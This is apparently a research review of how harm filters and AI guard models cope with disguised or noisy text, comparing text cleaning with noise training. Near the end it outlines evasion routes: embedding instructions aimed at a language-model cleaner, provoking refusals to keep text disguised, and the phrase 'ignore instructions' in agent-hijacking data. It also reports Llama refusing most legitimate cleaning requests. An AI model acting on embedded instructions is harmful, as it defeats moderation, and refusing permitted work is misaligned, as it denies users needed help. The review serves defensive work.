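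The gain on real misspellings was much smaller. On 571 tweets that already contained spelling errors, correction raised the share of racist tweets that a classifier caught from 61.7% to 68.1%. These percentages fit a total of 47 racist tweets, or a multiple of 47, so the improvement may come from as few as three tweets. The share of sexist tweets caught fell from 77.5% to 76.7%. In one sexist tweet, the corrector changed an abbreviation for "kill yourself" into "keys", and the classifier then misclassified the tweet.

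A word-recognition model predicts every word in the sentence, including those that look correct. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, used a small neural network that receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between. Swapping two inner letters therefore doesn't change the input, so the network receives the same input for "gadren" as for "garden".

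The test used film reviews, which a model had to classify as praise or criticism. An attacker who could try every single-character change inside a word cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. When a word recogniser cleaned the text first, accuracy under attack rose to 68% if the recogniser passed on unknown words unchanged, 73% if it used a second model with a larger vocabulary for them, and 75% if it replaced them with the neutral word "a".

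Replacing unrecognised words with a neutral word worked better than using the larger model, even though it left more words wrong (10.6% against 6.9%). Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can get by misspelling a word, divided by the number of misspellings tried. If twenty misspellings all become "a", the attacker has one option instead of twenty. This could hurt a harm filter more than it helps, because a slur missing from the recogniser's vocabulary would also become "a". The team did not test harmful text.

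### Giving similar spellings one code

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) attacked the same word recogniser more severely, allowing one typo in every word. Under this attack, the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. The paper's own defence groups words that typos could confuse and replaces every member of a group, however misspelt, with the group's most common word, rather than trying to recover the intended one.

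For example, "at" and "aunt" can both turn into "aut". If they are in different groups, "aut" can match only one of them, and an attacker can use it to change the code of the other. Putting all such words together removes the problem but makes many different words identical. The team chose its groups by maximising a weighted sum:

γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Stability is higher when a word's typos map to fewer different codes, and fidelity is higher when common words have their own codes. The weight γ was 0.3.

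Each sentence now has few possible codes, so a computer can usually check them all and calculate the exact accuracy against every typo the attacker may use. The table shows averages over six language tasks, none of them about harm.

| System | Accuracy, unaltered text | Accuracy, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with word recognition | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

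The first two results under attack come from a limited search, so a more thorough attacker could lower them further. The guarantee in the last row covers only one edit per word, and only if that edit leaves the first and last letters unchanged.

Accuracy on ordinary text drops by about 10 points, and the drop could be larger for a harm filter. "Burn" and "barn" are one letter apart, so they could easily share a code, and the filter couldn't then tell them apart. Fidelity also weights each word by its frequency in general English. Slurs are fairly rare there, so merging one with a common harmless word would hardly lower the fidelity score.

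### Treating the disguise as a cipher

Wu and colleagues tested their decipherment program on 537 offensive sentences, of which a simple classifier caught 86% in normal spelling and 62% in leetspeak. When the program deciphered each test set of 179 sentences as a whole, the classifier caught 82%. When it deciphered one sentence at a time, it had too little text to work out the pattern, and the classifier still caught only 62%. This seriously limits a filter that has to judge a single message, although a platform could pool messages from many users.

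The decipherment program had less advantage on disguised spellings that people had used in chat rooms. The classifier caught 71% of sentences with these spellings before cleaning, and 75% after cleaning by either the program or a noisy-channel spelling corrector. But the corrector had learnt from 3.4 million pairs of disguised and normal words, while the program had used none.

In the most realistic test, the team took 500 chat messages that a commercial filter had passed but a version two years newer had flagged. After decipherment, the old filter caught 51.6% of them without the two years of daily rule-writing that had gone into the newer version. All 500 messages were offensive, so the test did not measure how many harmless messages the program would have turned into offensive ones.

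### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can use both a character's appearance and its context to restore text. Cooper and colleagues tried two methods with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In the indirect method, a program replaced each non-Latin character with a blank and the model filled in the blanks. In the direct method, the model received the text with those characters left in and chose what to change. The direct method worked better for both models, and GPT-4o-mini's output scored 0.96 for similarity to the original tweets.

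The team mainly measured similarity, but they also ran four hate speech detectors on 700 real tweets containing look-alike characters. They compared the results with those for hand-cleaned versions of the tweets. The F1 scores are averages over the four detectors.

| Text given to the detectors | Similarity to hand-cleaned text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Unidecode, a transliteration tool | 0.69 | 0.41 |
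| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Cleaned by hand | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Cleaning the text with GPT-4o-mini restored nearly all of the detectors' lost performance. Unidecode's output was closer to the hand-cleaned text than Llama's, but it barely helped the detectors, so similarity to the hand-cleaned text does not reliably predict the filter's verdict.

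Cleaning also brings back false alarms that the disguises had suppressed. One of the four detectors missed 84% of hateful tweets before cleaning and 25% after GPT-4o-mini's direct cleaning. The published precision and recall imply that its false positive rate also rose, from about 11% to 36%, close to its 38% on hand-cleaned tweets.

Both models sometimes censored the words they were supposed to reveal. When one tweet spelled a swear word with a single look-alike letter, Llama replaced everything after the first letter with asterisks. Llama also refused to clean many tweets, depending on the examples in its instructions. With the worst set of examples it refused 95.1% of them, and refusals were most common when the examples contained offensive language. GPT-4o-mini never refused in the same trials. A small open model may therefore need careful testing before it is used to clean the texts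 that are most important for a harm filter to check.

### What cleaning costs

A cleaner processes every message, and most messages are harmless and undisguised. Simple rules seem fairly safe for ordinary English, since Meta's normaliser left the scores on unaltered posts almost unchanged. Methods that guess whole words do more damage. Pruthi and colleagues tested whether BERT could recognise two sentences with the same meaning. The version with the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because it changed correctly spelt names.

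Cleaning may also alter computer code. The cleaner in *Baszta* leaves web addresses, emails and numbers alone, but a variable name such as "s1" mixes letters and digits as leetspeak does. An English spelling corrector would treat many spellings in dialect and romanised text as errors, and could easily change the Hindi "acha" (good) to "ache". No published work seems to measure how often such changes alter a harm verdict.

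Look-alike tables can corrupt words in other scripts. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") becomes "cop" when a table replaces its three letters with Latin look-alikes. A cleaner could avoid this by changing only words that mix two alphabets, but it would then miss words made entirely of look-alikes, which were 172 of the 2,433 disguised spellings that Cooper and colleagues collected. Checking the language of the whole message would catch some of them, but not in a message that is actually half Russian.

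Cleaning also removes the evidence that someone was hiding a word. The classifier then receives the same text whether a slur was typed openly or disguised with three Cyrillic letters. A filter could keep this evidence by counting the changes and giving the classifier the count along with the cleaned text. Bhalerao and colleagues warn, however, that some people alter their text to protect themselves from surveillance in repressive regimes, and that a tool for undoing disguises could help expose them.

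The delay depends on the method. Meta's normaliser processes about 77 texts per second on one server processor, or 13 milliseconds per text. The live guard built by Lenin and colleagues takes about as long to score 35 word fragments. A language model is usually much slower, because it has to rewrite the whole message before the classifier can start. A platform could save time by sending only suspicious messages to the slower cleaner, but it would then need a way to recognise disguised text.

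Finally, users can attack the cleaner. Someone who knows that a filter corrects spelling can look for a misspelling that people read as a threat but the corrector turns into a harmless word. If the cleaner is a language model, the message can also include instructions to it, such as a request to leave out anything rude. And if the filter falls back on the uncleaned text when the model refuses to clean it, a user can keep the text obfuscated by provoking a refusal.

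## Does training on noisy text make a filter robust?

Training a classifier on corrupted text often recovers about half of the accuracy lost to corruption, usually with little loss of accuracy on clean text. It helps less with kinds of noise missing from the training data. It can also make a filter treat odd spelling as a sign of harm, so that it flags harmless messages with typos.

### Two training objectives

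In 2020, Namysl and colleagues compared two ways of training on noisy text. Both start from the standard loss L(x, c), which is small when the model gives a high probability to c, the correct label of a clean text x. Training adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible. Both methods also use y, a corrupted copy of x.

Data augmentation adds the loss on the corrupted copy, which keeps the label of the original:

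L_augm = L(x, c) + α L(y, c)

Stability training instead adds a penalty if the model's outputs for the two copies differ:

L_stabil = L(x, c) + α D(x, y)

D(x, y) = Σ P(k|x) log [P(k|x) / P(k|y)]

The sum runs over all possible labels k, and α sets the weight of the added term. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the model gives both copies the same probabilities.

Suppose a harm classifier gives a threat a score of 0.9 in normal spelling and 0.4 with a typo. With α = 1, augmentation adds 0.92 to the loss and stability training adds 0.55. If the misspelt copy's score rises to 0.85, these terms fall to 0.16 and 0.01. The methods differ more when the model is wrong about the clean text. If it gives the correctly spelt threat a score of 0.2, the stability term pushes the misspelt copy's score towards that low value, while augmentation still pushes it towards 1. However, the stability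 term contains no label, so a developer could also apply it to unlabelled text.

The team tested both methods on finding the names of people, places and organisations, not on detecting harm. The training noise was random, at a level of 10%, while the test noise came from Tesseract's character confusion matrix and from lists of real misspellings. The table shows F1 scores for two of the eight combinations of model and dataset. FLAIR is a language model that reads text one character at a time.

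| Model | Test text | Standard training | Augmentation | Stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, English | Clean | 90.9 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| | OCR errors | 68.2 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| | Misspellings | 65.7 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| FLAIR, German | Clean | 85.1 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| | OCR errors | 58.6 | 72.0 | 70.2 |
| | Misspellings | 68.0 | 78.6 | 75.7 |

Across all eight combinations, augmentation raised scores on text with OCR errors by 8–13 points and changed scores on clean text by less than 0.6 points. Stability training did slightly worse on average. After augmentation, BERT still scored 11.5 points lower on text with OCR errors than on clean text.

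In both name finding and harm detection, a few rare words often determine the answer. But nobody chose these errors to mislead the model, as someone trying to evade a filter would.

Brom and Li found a similar partial recovery with short voice-assistant commands. Adding noise to half of the training examples raised accuracy on noisy Portuguese commands from 93.0% to 94.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean ones, and did not reduce accuracy on clean commands.

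The loss of accuracy on clean text is sometimes larger. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that training on texts altered to mislead toxicity classifiers lowered accuracy on ordinary comments from the Jigsaw dataset by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Less than a tenth of Jigsaw comments are toxic, so a loss of 10.9 points almost certainly includes many new false alarms. On another dataset, ToxiGen, the same method raised accuracy on altered texts by 45–59 points.

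### Is random noise enough?

Random noise is easy to generate because it needs no examples of real errors. In the 2020 experiments, training on realistic OCR errors was at most slightly better than training on random noise. However, both the realistic training noise and the test noise came from a confusion matrix, which alters each character independently. In 2021, Namysl and colleagues repeated the comparison on real OCR output. They also included noise from their neural network that imitates the errors of Tesseract 4. The table shows F1 scores for finding names in English text after training on each kind of noise.

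| Training noise | Clean text | Tesseract 4 | Tesseract 3 | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 84.7 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| Random | 92.4 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 90.8 |
| Confusion matrix | 92.6 | 88.6 | 85.3 | 90.8 |
| Neural network | 92.8 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 90.9 |

On text read by Tesseract 4, training on random noise added 3.3 points, compared with 4.7 for the most realistic noise. Realistic noise had no clear advantage on text read by the older Tesseract 3 or on misspellings.

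Unlabelled noisy text helped more than realistic errors did. The team retrained the underlying language model on the OCR output of 10 million sentences, then trained the name finder with random noise as before. Scores rose to 90.1 on Tesseract 4 and 87.3 on Tesseract 3. This method could suit developers who filter scanned archives, which contain plenty of OCR text but few harm labels.

In *Cheap Character Noise for OCR-Robust Multilingual Embeddings*, Michail, Opitz and colleagues (2025) also used random noise. Their aim was to improve searches of scanned collections. A text embedding is like a word embedding for a whole text, and search software uses it to find texts with similar meanings. The team took 20,000 sentences from German and French translations of TED talks and changed 5% of the characters in each. They then trained existing embedding models to give each sentence and its noisy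 copy similar embeddings, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

In most of the tests, the model received a clean German or French sentence and had to pick its translation from five candidates. The candidates were clean in one of these tests and were Tesseract 3 output in the rest. The last test used real scans of newspapers in Luxembourgish, a language that the added training did not include. The table shows accuracy for one of the two models.

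| Text to search | Before noise training | After noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Clear print | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Old-fashioned type or distorted scans | 79.1% | 83.4% |
| Speckled scans | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| Luxembourgish newspapers, 1840–1950 | 83.8% | 88.0% |

Accuracy rose in every test, but much of the gain seems to be a general improvement. The gap between clean text and speckled scans did not shrink. The team did not train on the TED talks without noise, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the noise. They made that comparison on news sentences, where noise added 0.6 points on old-fashioned type and distorted scans, 0.2 on speckled scans and 1.2 on the Luxembourgish newspapers.

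Training on realistic noise again helped mainly when the test text had similar noise. Models trained on Tesseract's errors beat the one trained on random noise by 1–2 points on the same kinds of scans. But on the Luxembourgish newspapers, the model trained on random noise scored 87.9%, while those trained on realistic noise scored 84.3% and 82.8%.

Random noise therefore seems a good default for text from many or unknown sources. Realistic noise may be worth the effort when all the text comes from one known scanner. It may also matter more for harm filters than these averages suggest, because random noise almost never produces scanning errors like "bum" for "burn".

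### An early test on toxic comments

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, applied noise training to harm filters. They listed the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxic comments. They then altered each occurrence of these words in the test comments by scrambling its letters, inserting look-alike characters or replacing it with a similarly spelt word. They also repeated harmless phrases at the end of comments to dilute the toxic part.

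These changes reduced the share of toxic Wikipedia comments that BERT caught from 91.4% to 60.4%. Training on comments altered in the same way raised it to 76.5%. On a smaller set of tweets, the share fell from 72.1% to 34.2%, and training raised it only to 44.6%. The F1 score on clean text dropped by 3 points for the Wikipedia comments and 4.5 for the tweets.

Some of the recovery came from flagging more comments, both toxic and harmless. The published scores imply that precision on the altered Wikipedia comments fell from about 59% to 51% and false positives rose by about 70%. But the AUC rose from 0.901 to 0.940, so the classifier also got better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones.

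The test favored filters trained on noisy text, because the training and test noise came from the same word list and alterations. Kurita and colleagues say that having to know an attack in advance is a major limitation, since an attacker can easily switch to other words.

### Noise the model has not seen

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how well training on noisy text carries over to new disguises. They altered Jigsaw comments in nine ways, including repeated letters, missing letters, abbreviations and added distracting text. A BERT classifier trained on one kind of disguise did well on that kind but worse on almost all the others, and on many it did no better than guessing.

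Training on all nine kinds of disguise together gave an average accuracy of 85.9%. But platforms usually see new disguises one at a time, and training on them in sequence gave only 78.3% because the classifier partly forgot the earlier ones. The team's own system keeps some old examples in the training data and uses a language model to suggest what each disguised text might mean. It reached 86.5%, or 82.0% without those suggestions.

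These averages cover only disguises the classifiers had trained on, so they do not show how well a broadly trained classifier would handle a tenth kind. More training on extreme disguises may also not help with milder ones. The system did better on *NoisyHate*, the collection of comments with spellings people have really used, when the team cut its training data to between 20% and 60% of its original size.

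Training on one disguise may transfer poorly to others partly because of how tokenisers split words. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that changing one character disturbs the sequence of tokens far more than dropping a whole word. It also reports that training on noise can make a model robust to noise at a chosen scale, such as characters or words. A developer who wants a filter to cope with typos should therefore probably train it on typos, not just on text with missing words.

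### When noise becomes a sign of harm

Noise training can also fail because of which texts are noisy. Disguised text often comes from collections of attacks, in which nearly every example is harmful. Suppose a developer has 9,000 clean training texts and adds 1,000 noisy ones, mostly attacks (all the counts are invented):

| Training texts | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 8,000 | 11% |
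| Noisy, mostly attacks | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Noisy, with 7,100 harmless texts added | 900 | 7,200 | 11% |

A classifier trained on the first two rows can label 90% of the noisy texts correctly by calling them all harmful, so the training does little to make it learn what the texts mean.

Suppose a message's words are four times as common in harmless texts as in harmful ones. If the message is clean, the odds of harm are 1,000 to 32,000, a probability of 3%. If it contains typos, the odds are 900 to 400, a probability of 69%, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. Adding the extra harmless texts in the third row changes the odds to 900 to 28,800, which lowers the probability to 3% again.

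A test containing only disguised attacks would not reveal the problem. IBM's Granite Guardian models may have learned something similar, since they flagged nearly every harmless prompt in leetspeak.

Researchers have found the same kind of shortcut in other training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models take refusal wording as a sign that an answer is safe, because refusals in their training data were almost always labeled harmless. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes AI agents trained to resist hijacked instructions. Phrases such as "ignore instructions" were common in the attacks and rare in the harmless examples, so the agents learned to react to the phrases, refusing harmless text that contained them and obeying attacks that didn't.

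The remedy is to add harmless text with the same kinds and amounts of noise as the harmful text. If the harmful examples contained look-alike characters and the harmless ones only typos, a model could still learn that look-alikes mean harm. The simplest way to prevent this is to alter texts regardless of their labels. The augmentation method of Namysl and colleagues does this by making one corrupted copy of every text. Kurita and colleagues altered only words associated with toxicity, so toxic comments probably received more noise than harmless ones. This may explain some of their extra false positives.

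For the KOTOX dataset, Lee and colleagues disguised toxic and neutral Korean sentences with the same rules. Training on the disguised sentences instead of the originals raised RoBERTa's F1 score on disguised text from 70.0 to 85.0. Because neutral sentences were disguised too, a model that flagged all disguised text would have scored far lower. On ordinary sentences, RoBERTa's score stayed at about 92 and XLM-R's rose from 95.1 to 96.3. But the test used the same rules as the training, so it did not measure how the models would handle new disguises.

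If harmful text makes up the same share of the clean and noisy training examples, the model learns not to treat noise as evidence of harm. On a platform where disguised messages are more often harmful, this may discard a useful signal. The platform could instead train on the shares of harmful text it measures in its own clean and noisy traffic, but people who make many typos would then face more false positives.

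*DecipherGuard* (2025) seems to be a counterexample. It reports few false alarms from a version of Llama Guard trained only on disguised harmful prompts, with no safe examples. The paper attributes this to a training method that freezes the original model and adjusts a small set of added values, equal to about 0.06% of its size. A low false alarm rate is reassuring only if the test includes disguised harmless prompts, since a model that flags any disguised text could still pass harmless prompts in normal spelling.

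### A guard trained on both kinds of noisy text

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* tries to avoid the shortcut by altering both harmful and harmless examples. It describes a guard with 0.6 billion parameters that works in Russian and English. Of the guard's 464,092 training examples, 38,729 were altered in eight ways. The altered requests include about four harmful ones for every five harmless ones.

The main test set is in Russian and pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on related topics, such as drugs and pharmacology. The developers wrote it and used it while improving the model, so the results may be somewhat inflated.

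| Form of the request | In training? | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Yes | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | No | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | No | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Replaced characters | Yes | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Latin letters | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |
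| Informal rewriting | No | 10.7% | 30.7% |

The guard's false positive rate was 13.9% on altered harmless requests and 1.6% on unaltered ones. This gap overstates the effect of the alterations, because the unaltered set also contains thousands of easier requests. The rate was already 5.3% on the original versions of the 450 harmless requests that the developers altered.

The guard also missed more harmful requests after the alterations, 12.3% compared with 4.1%. It may be losing information, since a model that simply treated noise as harm would have missed fewer. If a damaged word was the only clue that a question was about pharmacology and not illegal drugs, the guard can't reliably distinguish the two, so it will sometimes flag harmless requests and sometimes miss harmful ones. Noise could still count as weak evidence of harm, because the guard's built-in instructions list hiding a request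 in leetspeak as a kind of attack.

Small details of the training noise may matter a lot, as text typed with the wrong keyboard layout shows. A Russian speaker who forgets to switch from the English layout types "ghbdtn" instead of "привет" ("hello"). An earlier version of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered this way. The developers found that their training program turned several Russian letters into punctuation marks, while their test program left five of those letters unchanged and converted a sixth differently. They changed the training program to match the test program and later adjusted the mix of altered examples, and the released guard missed 12.5% of these requests.

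The two versions differ in several ways, so the developers do not credit the whole improvement to the matching noise. The change may not help real users much. On a standard Russian keyboard, the five letters share keys with punctuation marks, so the old training examples were probably closer to what people type by mistake.

The filter also flagged more harmless requests when it missed fewer harmful ones. The version just before the released one missed only 6.1% of harmful wrong-layout requests but flagged 35.8% of harmless ones. Adjusting the mix of examples lowered the false positives to 26.2% but doubled the misses. A later round of training reduced the false positives to 22.2%, but misses on disguised requests in general rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, so the developers did not adopt that version.

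A larger model might reduce both kinds of error. In a comparison of many guards on the same altered requests, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, also with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 12% of harmless requests and missed 21% of harmful ones. The version with 8 billion parameters flagged 5% and missed 15%. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed slightly fewer harmful requests than the 8-billion version (13%) but flagged more than twice as many harmless ones (13%). Its typical delay was 14 milliseconds, compared with 153 for the 8-billion version.

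## Should a filter correct first, train on noise, or do both?

Most filters should probably be trained on noisy text and also undo reversible changes when in use. Few experiments compare the approaches on the same data. In 2021, noise-aware training clearly beat two correctors on scanned text. In 2026, a language model that restored disguised text messages did somewhat better than extra training on disguised examples, and combining the two did better still.

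### Noise training against correction on scanned text

Namysl and colleagues (2021) put two correctors in front of a standard model: Natas, a neural network that rewrites misread words one at a time, and Hunspell, a spelling checker. They compared these with noise-aware training that imitated Tesseract's errors and used no corrector. The table shows F1 scores for finding names and accuracy for labelling parts of speech.

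| Task | Method | Clean text | Tesseract 4 | Tesseract 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Standard model | 92.5 | 84.7 | 80.5 |
| | Hunspell first | 92.5 | 85.8 | 82.2 |
| | Natas first | 92.5 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| | Noise training | 92.8 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Parts of speech | Standard model | 97.0 | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| | Hunspell first | 97.0 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| | Natas first | 97.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| | Noise training | 96.8 | 93.7 | 91.4 |

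On names in Tesseract 4 output, noise training recovered 60% of the loss and Hunspell 14%. In early trials, the correctors changed so many correct words that the team added every word in the test sets to their dictionaries. The correctors still did badly despite this unfair advantage, which probably explains why they didn't worsen results on clean text. Natas still did poorly on names, which are rare in ordinary writing. Slurs and code words are rare too, so a harm filter could have the same problem.

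Both correctors in the experiment were far weaker than the best language models of 2026, which remove most scanning errors, so strong correction might now match noise training. The team also never put a corrector in front of a noise-trained model, so the effect of doing both is untested.

### Tailored repairs for hate speech

Moh, Moh and Khieu (2020) argue in *No "Love" Lost* that repairs designed for particular disguises work at least as well as retraining a hate speech classifier on disguised text. A student project by Khieu (2019), *TSAR*, gives the detailed results for seven combinations of classifier and dataset. The table shows average F1 scores.

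| Alteration | Unaltered text | Altered text | After repair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Missing spaces, two character-based classifiers | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Missing spaces, five word-based classifiers | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.57 | not tested |
| An added friendly word | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Extra letters around every word | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.64 | not tested |

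The repairs worked well, but this is weak evidence against noise training. The "retraining" for typos replaced misspelt words with dictionary spellings in both the training and test data, so it was partly correction itself. Only the test on missing spaces compared repair directly with noise training, and neither did better.

Khieu also chose each repair program knowing which alteration the text contained. When Khieu removed the spaces and added extra letters, every F1 score fell to 0.04 or below, and Khieu tested no repair for that combination. A separate classifier identified the type of alteration with an F1 score of 0.99, so a filter could use one to choose the repair. Khieu did not test the classifier and repairs together, and warns that the repair for added words may cause false positives on neutral text.

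### Learning to restore text without rewriting it

*ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. It used the same 9-billion-parameter model for every method to classify 1,000 real Chinese text messages as fraud, gambling, pornography or harmless.

| Method | Accuracy | Risky messages caught | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | 75.8% | 79.2% | 0.67 s |
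| The same, with 20,000 more disguised messages | 80.6% | 85.1% | 0.68 s |
| Restore the text, then classify it | 83.4% | 86.2% | 1.42 s |
| Learn restoration during training | 86.6% | 89.5% | 0.71 s |

Correcting the text before classifying it doubled the delay and worked slightly better than adding training examples. The pipeline that corrected text first also used a classifier trained on disguised messages, so it combined both approaches.

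The best method also combined correction with training on noisy text, but without a separate correction step. The model first learned to mark the disguised parts of a message, name the type of disguise and write out the restored text. It then trained mainly on producing only the classification label, with 10% of the examples still requiring the full restoration to preserve that skill. In use it produces only the label, so it is almost as fast as an ordinary classifier.

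None of the harmless messages contained deliberately disguised text, so the test can't show whether the model learned to read disguised text or partly learned to treat disguise as a sign of harm.

Kurita and colleagues had tried a similar idea on toxic comments. They trained a network to predict the original words from altered ones, then gave a classifier the network's internal representation instead of corrected text. After noise training, this classifier caught 73.3% of altered toxic Wikipedia comments and BERT caught 76.5%. Averaging their scores raised the share to 79.9%. The published scores imply that precision stayed at about 51–52%, so averaging caught more toxic comments without noticeably raising the share of false alarms among flagged comments.

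Cleaning can also help where retraining has done little. Bitton and colleagues tested hate speech classifiers retrained over several rounds on posts written to fool them. Scores on unaltered posts rose from 57.8 in the first round to 81.1 in the fourth. With invisible characters in the posts, the fourth-round classifier scored only 49.0, and cleaning brought it back to 81.1. The team recommends retraining for changes in wording and cleaning for changes in characters. In *Baszta*, a cleaner further raised the score on leetspeak, even though the classifier had seen leetspeak in training.

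### Why cleaning the training data can backfire

A developer who cleans incoming text may want to clean the training data too, so that the two match. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that this can remove useful examples. They built a detector of AI-written text and tested it on RAID, a benchmark of original texts and versions altered in eleven ways. Their cleaner replaces look-alike characters, deletes invisible ones and removes extra spaces. Cleaning made many altered training texts identical to the originals, so the usual removal of duplicates discarded them, leaving only 1,223 texts from a sample of 1,892.

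The table shows the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%.

| Training text | Text in use | All test texts | Unaltered texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% |

A detector trained on cleaned text but run on raw text caught 11% of AI-written texts containing look-alike characters and 1% of those containing invisible spaces. When it was trained on raw text instead, it caught 86% and 74%. Training it on raw text and also cleaning each text before checking it raised both figures to 97%.

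The benefit of cleaning text in use is well supported, because each comparison used the same trained model with and without the cleaner. When the filter also cleans text in use, the benefit of training on raw text is less certain, because the difference was only 2.1 points, while three training runs of a single design differed by up to 10.7 points. Raw training also did better in a second set of models with an added component, at 94.7% compared with 87.5% for training on cleaned text.

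Harm filters may well behave similarly. Look-alikes and invisible characters also break up words in a harm classifier's input, and a harm dataset with several altered copies of each post would lose them in the same way. These two alterations also caused most of the trouble for Fast-DetectGPT, a detector with a very different design.

However, these results may not apply to safety filters. RAID alters both human-written and AI-written texts, so strange characters don't show who wrote them. In harm datasets, disguised texts are mostly harmful, so training on uncleaned text could teach a filter to flag the disguise itself. AI-written text also differs from human writing in style throughout a document, whereas a harm verdict may depend on one word that the cleaner could corrupt. The tests covered only English, and a cleaner that strips accents, as this one does, would lose meaning in many other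 languages. Even in English, cleaning substantially improved detection in only two of the twelve categories of text and slightly lowered it in nine.

### Acting on the higher of two scores

A simple combined design scores both the raw and the cleaned text and acts on the higher score. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) describes a prompt-injection filter that uses a similar idea. Its rules search four versions of each text, including the original and a normalised one.

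If a corrector changes a genuine threat into something harmless, the raw score can still reveal it. However, a harmless text now has two chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose that on texts the cleaner changes, the raw score misses 40% of harmful texts and flags 2% of harmless ones, while the cleaned score misses 20% and flags 3%. If the errors are independent, the rates for the higher score are:

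FNR = 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%

FPR = 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.9%

In practice the errors would overlap, especially if one classifier produces both scores. If three-quarters of the harmful texts missed after cleaning also have low raw scores, and half of the raw score's false alarms remain after cleaning, then using the higher score misses 15% of harmful texts and flags 4% of harmless ones. The table applies these assumed rates to 500 harmful and 9,500 harmless texts.

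| Score used | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 200 | 190 | 61% |
| Cleaned | 100 | 285 | 58% |
| Higher, independent errors | 40 | 469 | 50% |
| Higher, overlapping errors | 75 | 380 | 53% |

With overlapping errors, using the higher of the two scores catches 25 more harmful texts than using the cleaned score alone, but adds 95 false alarms. A developer could instead catch more harmful texts by lowering the threshold on the cleaned score until it flagged 380 harmless ones. Using two scores is worthwhile only if it catches more harmful texts than this lower threshold does. Texts that the cleaner leaves unchanged get the same score twice, so the error rates on them do not change.

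### Scoring several possible readings

If a corrector offers several readings, a filter can approximate the ideal-filter formula by weighting each reading's harm score by its probability. In the earlier example, where a scanned "bum" might have been "burn", this would flag a text that the filter would let through if it scored only the most likely reading.

Taking the highest score among the readings would be riskier. If each of ten readings had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless text would have a 9.6% chance of being flagged. Weighting the scores by how probable each reading is avoids most of this problem, but it needs accurate probabilities.

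### Sending difficult texts to a stronger model or a person

A filter can save the checks that need the most computing power for texts with heavy corruption, many corrections or a large gap between the raw and cleaned scores, where a stronger model may help. In the test on Chinese text messages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 94.1% of risky messages without special training, compared with 89.5% for the best small model. But it is almost 180 times as large, so running it on every message would take a lot of computing power.

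Referrals can also hide a filter's weaknesses. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested their own filter on requests of which about 70% were malicious. It referred 68.5% of all requests to a person and blocked only 1%. It also referred 10% of the harmless requests, and its false positive rate was 11.7% if referrals counted as flags but 1.5% if only blocks did. Adding a local language model to review about a third of requests, at 2.5 seconds each, cut referrals from 3,424 to 1,932 by blocking 1,443 more malicious requests and 49 more harmless ones.

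That filter referred texts to human reviewers when their risk scores were ambiguous. A rule that referred heavily corrupted texts instead could refer far fewer. Even so, a platform that referred 0.1% of 10 million daily posts would need 83 hours of human review a day at 30 seconds per post. People trying to evade the filter could also flood the review queue with harmless corrupted posts.

### Which design suits which filter?

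| | Scanned archives | User posts | Guard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost of a miss | Some harmful training text | Abuse reaches its target | Possibly dangerous help |
| Main cost of a false alarm | Loss of scarce text | Removal of a legitimate post | A blocked or diverted request |
| Volume | Millions of long pages | Billions of short posts | Every prompt, document and tool result |
| Acceptable delay | Hours or days | Seconds | Milliseconds for most requests |
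| Adaptive adversary | Rarely | Yes | Yes, often with many attempts |

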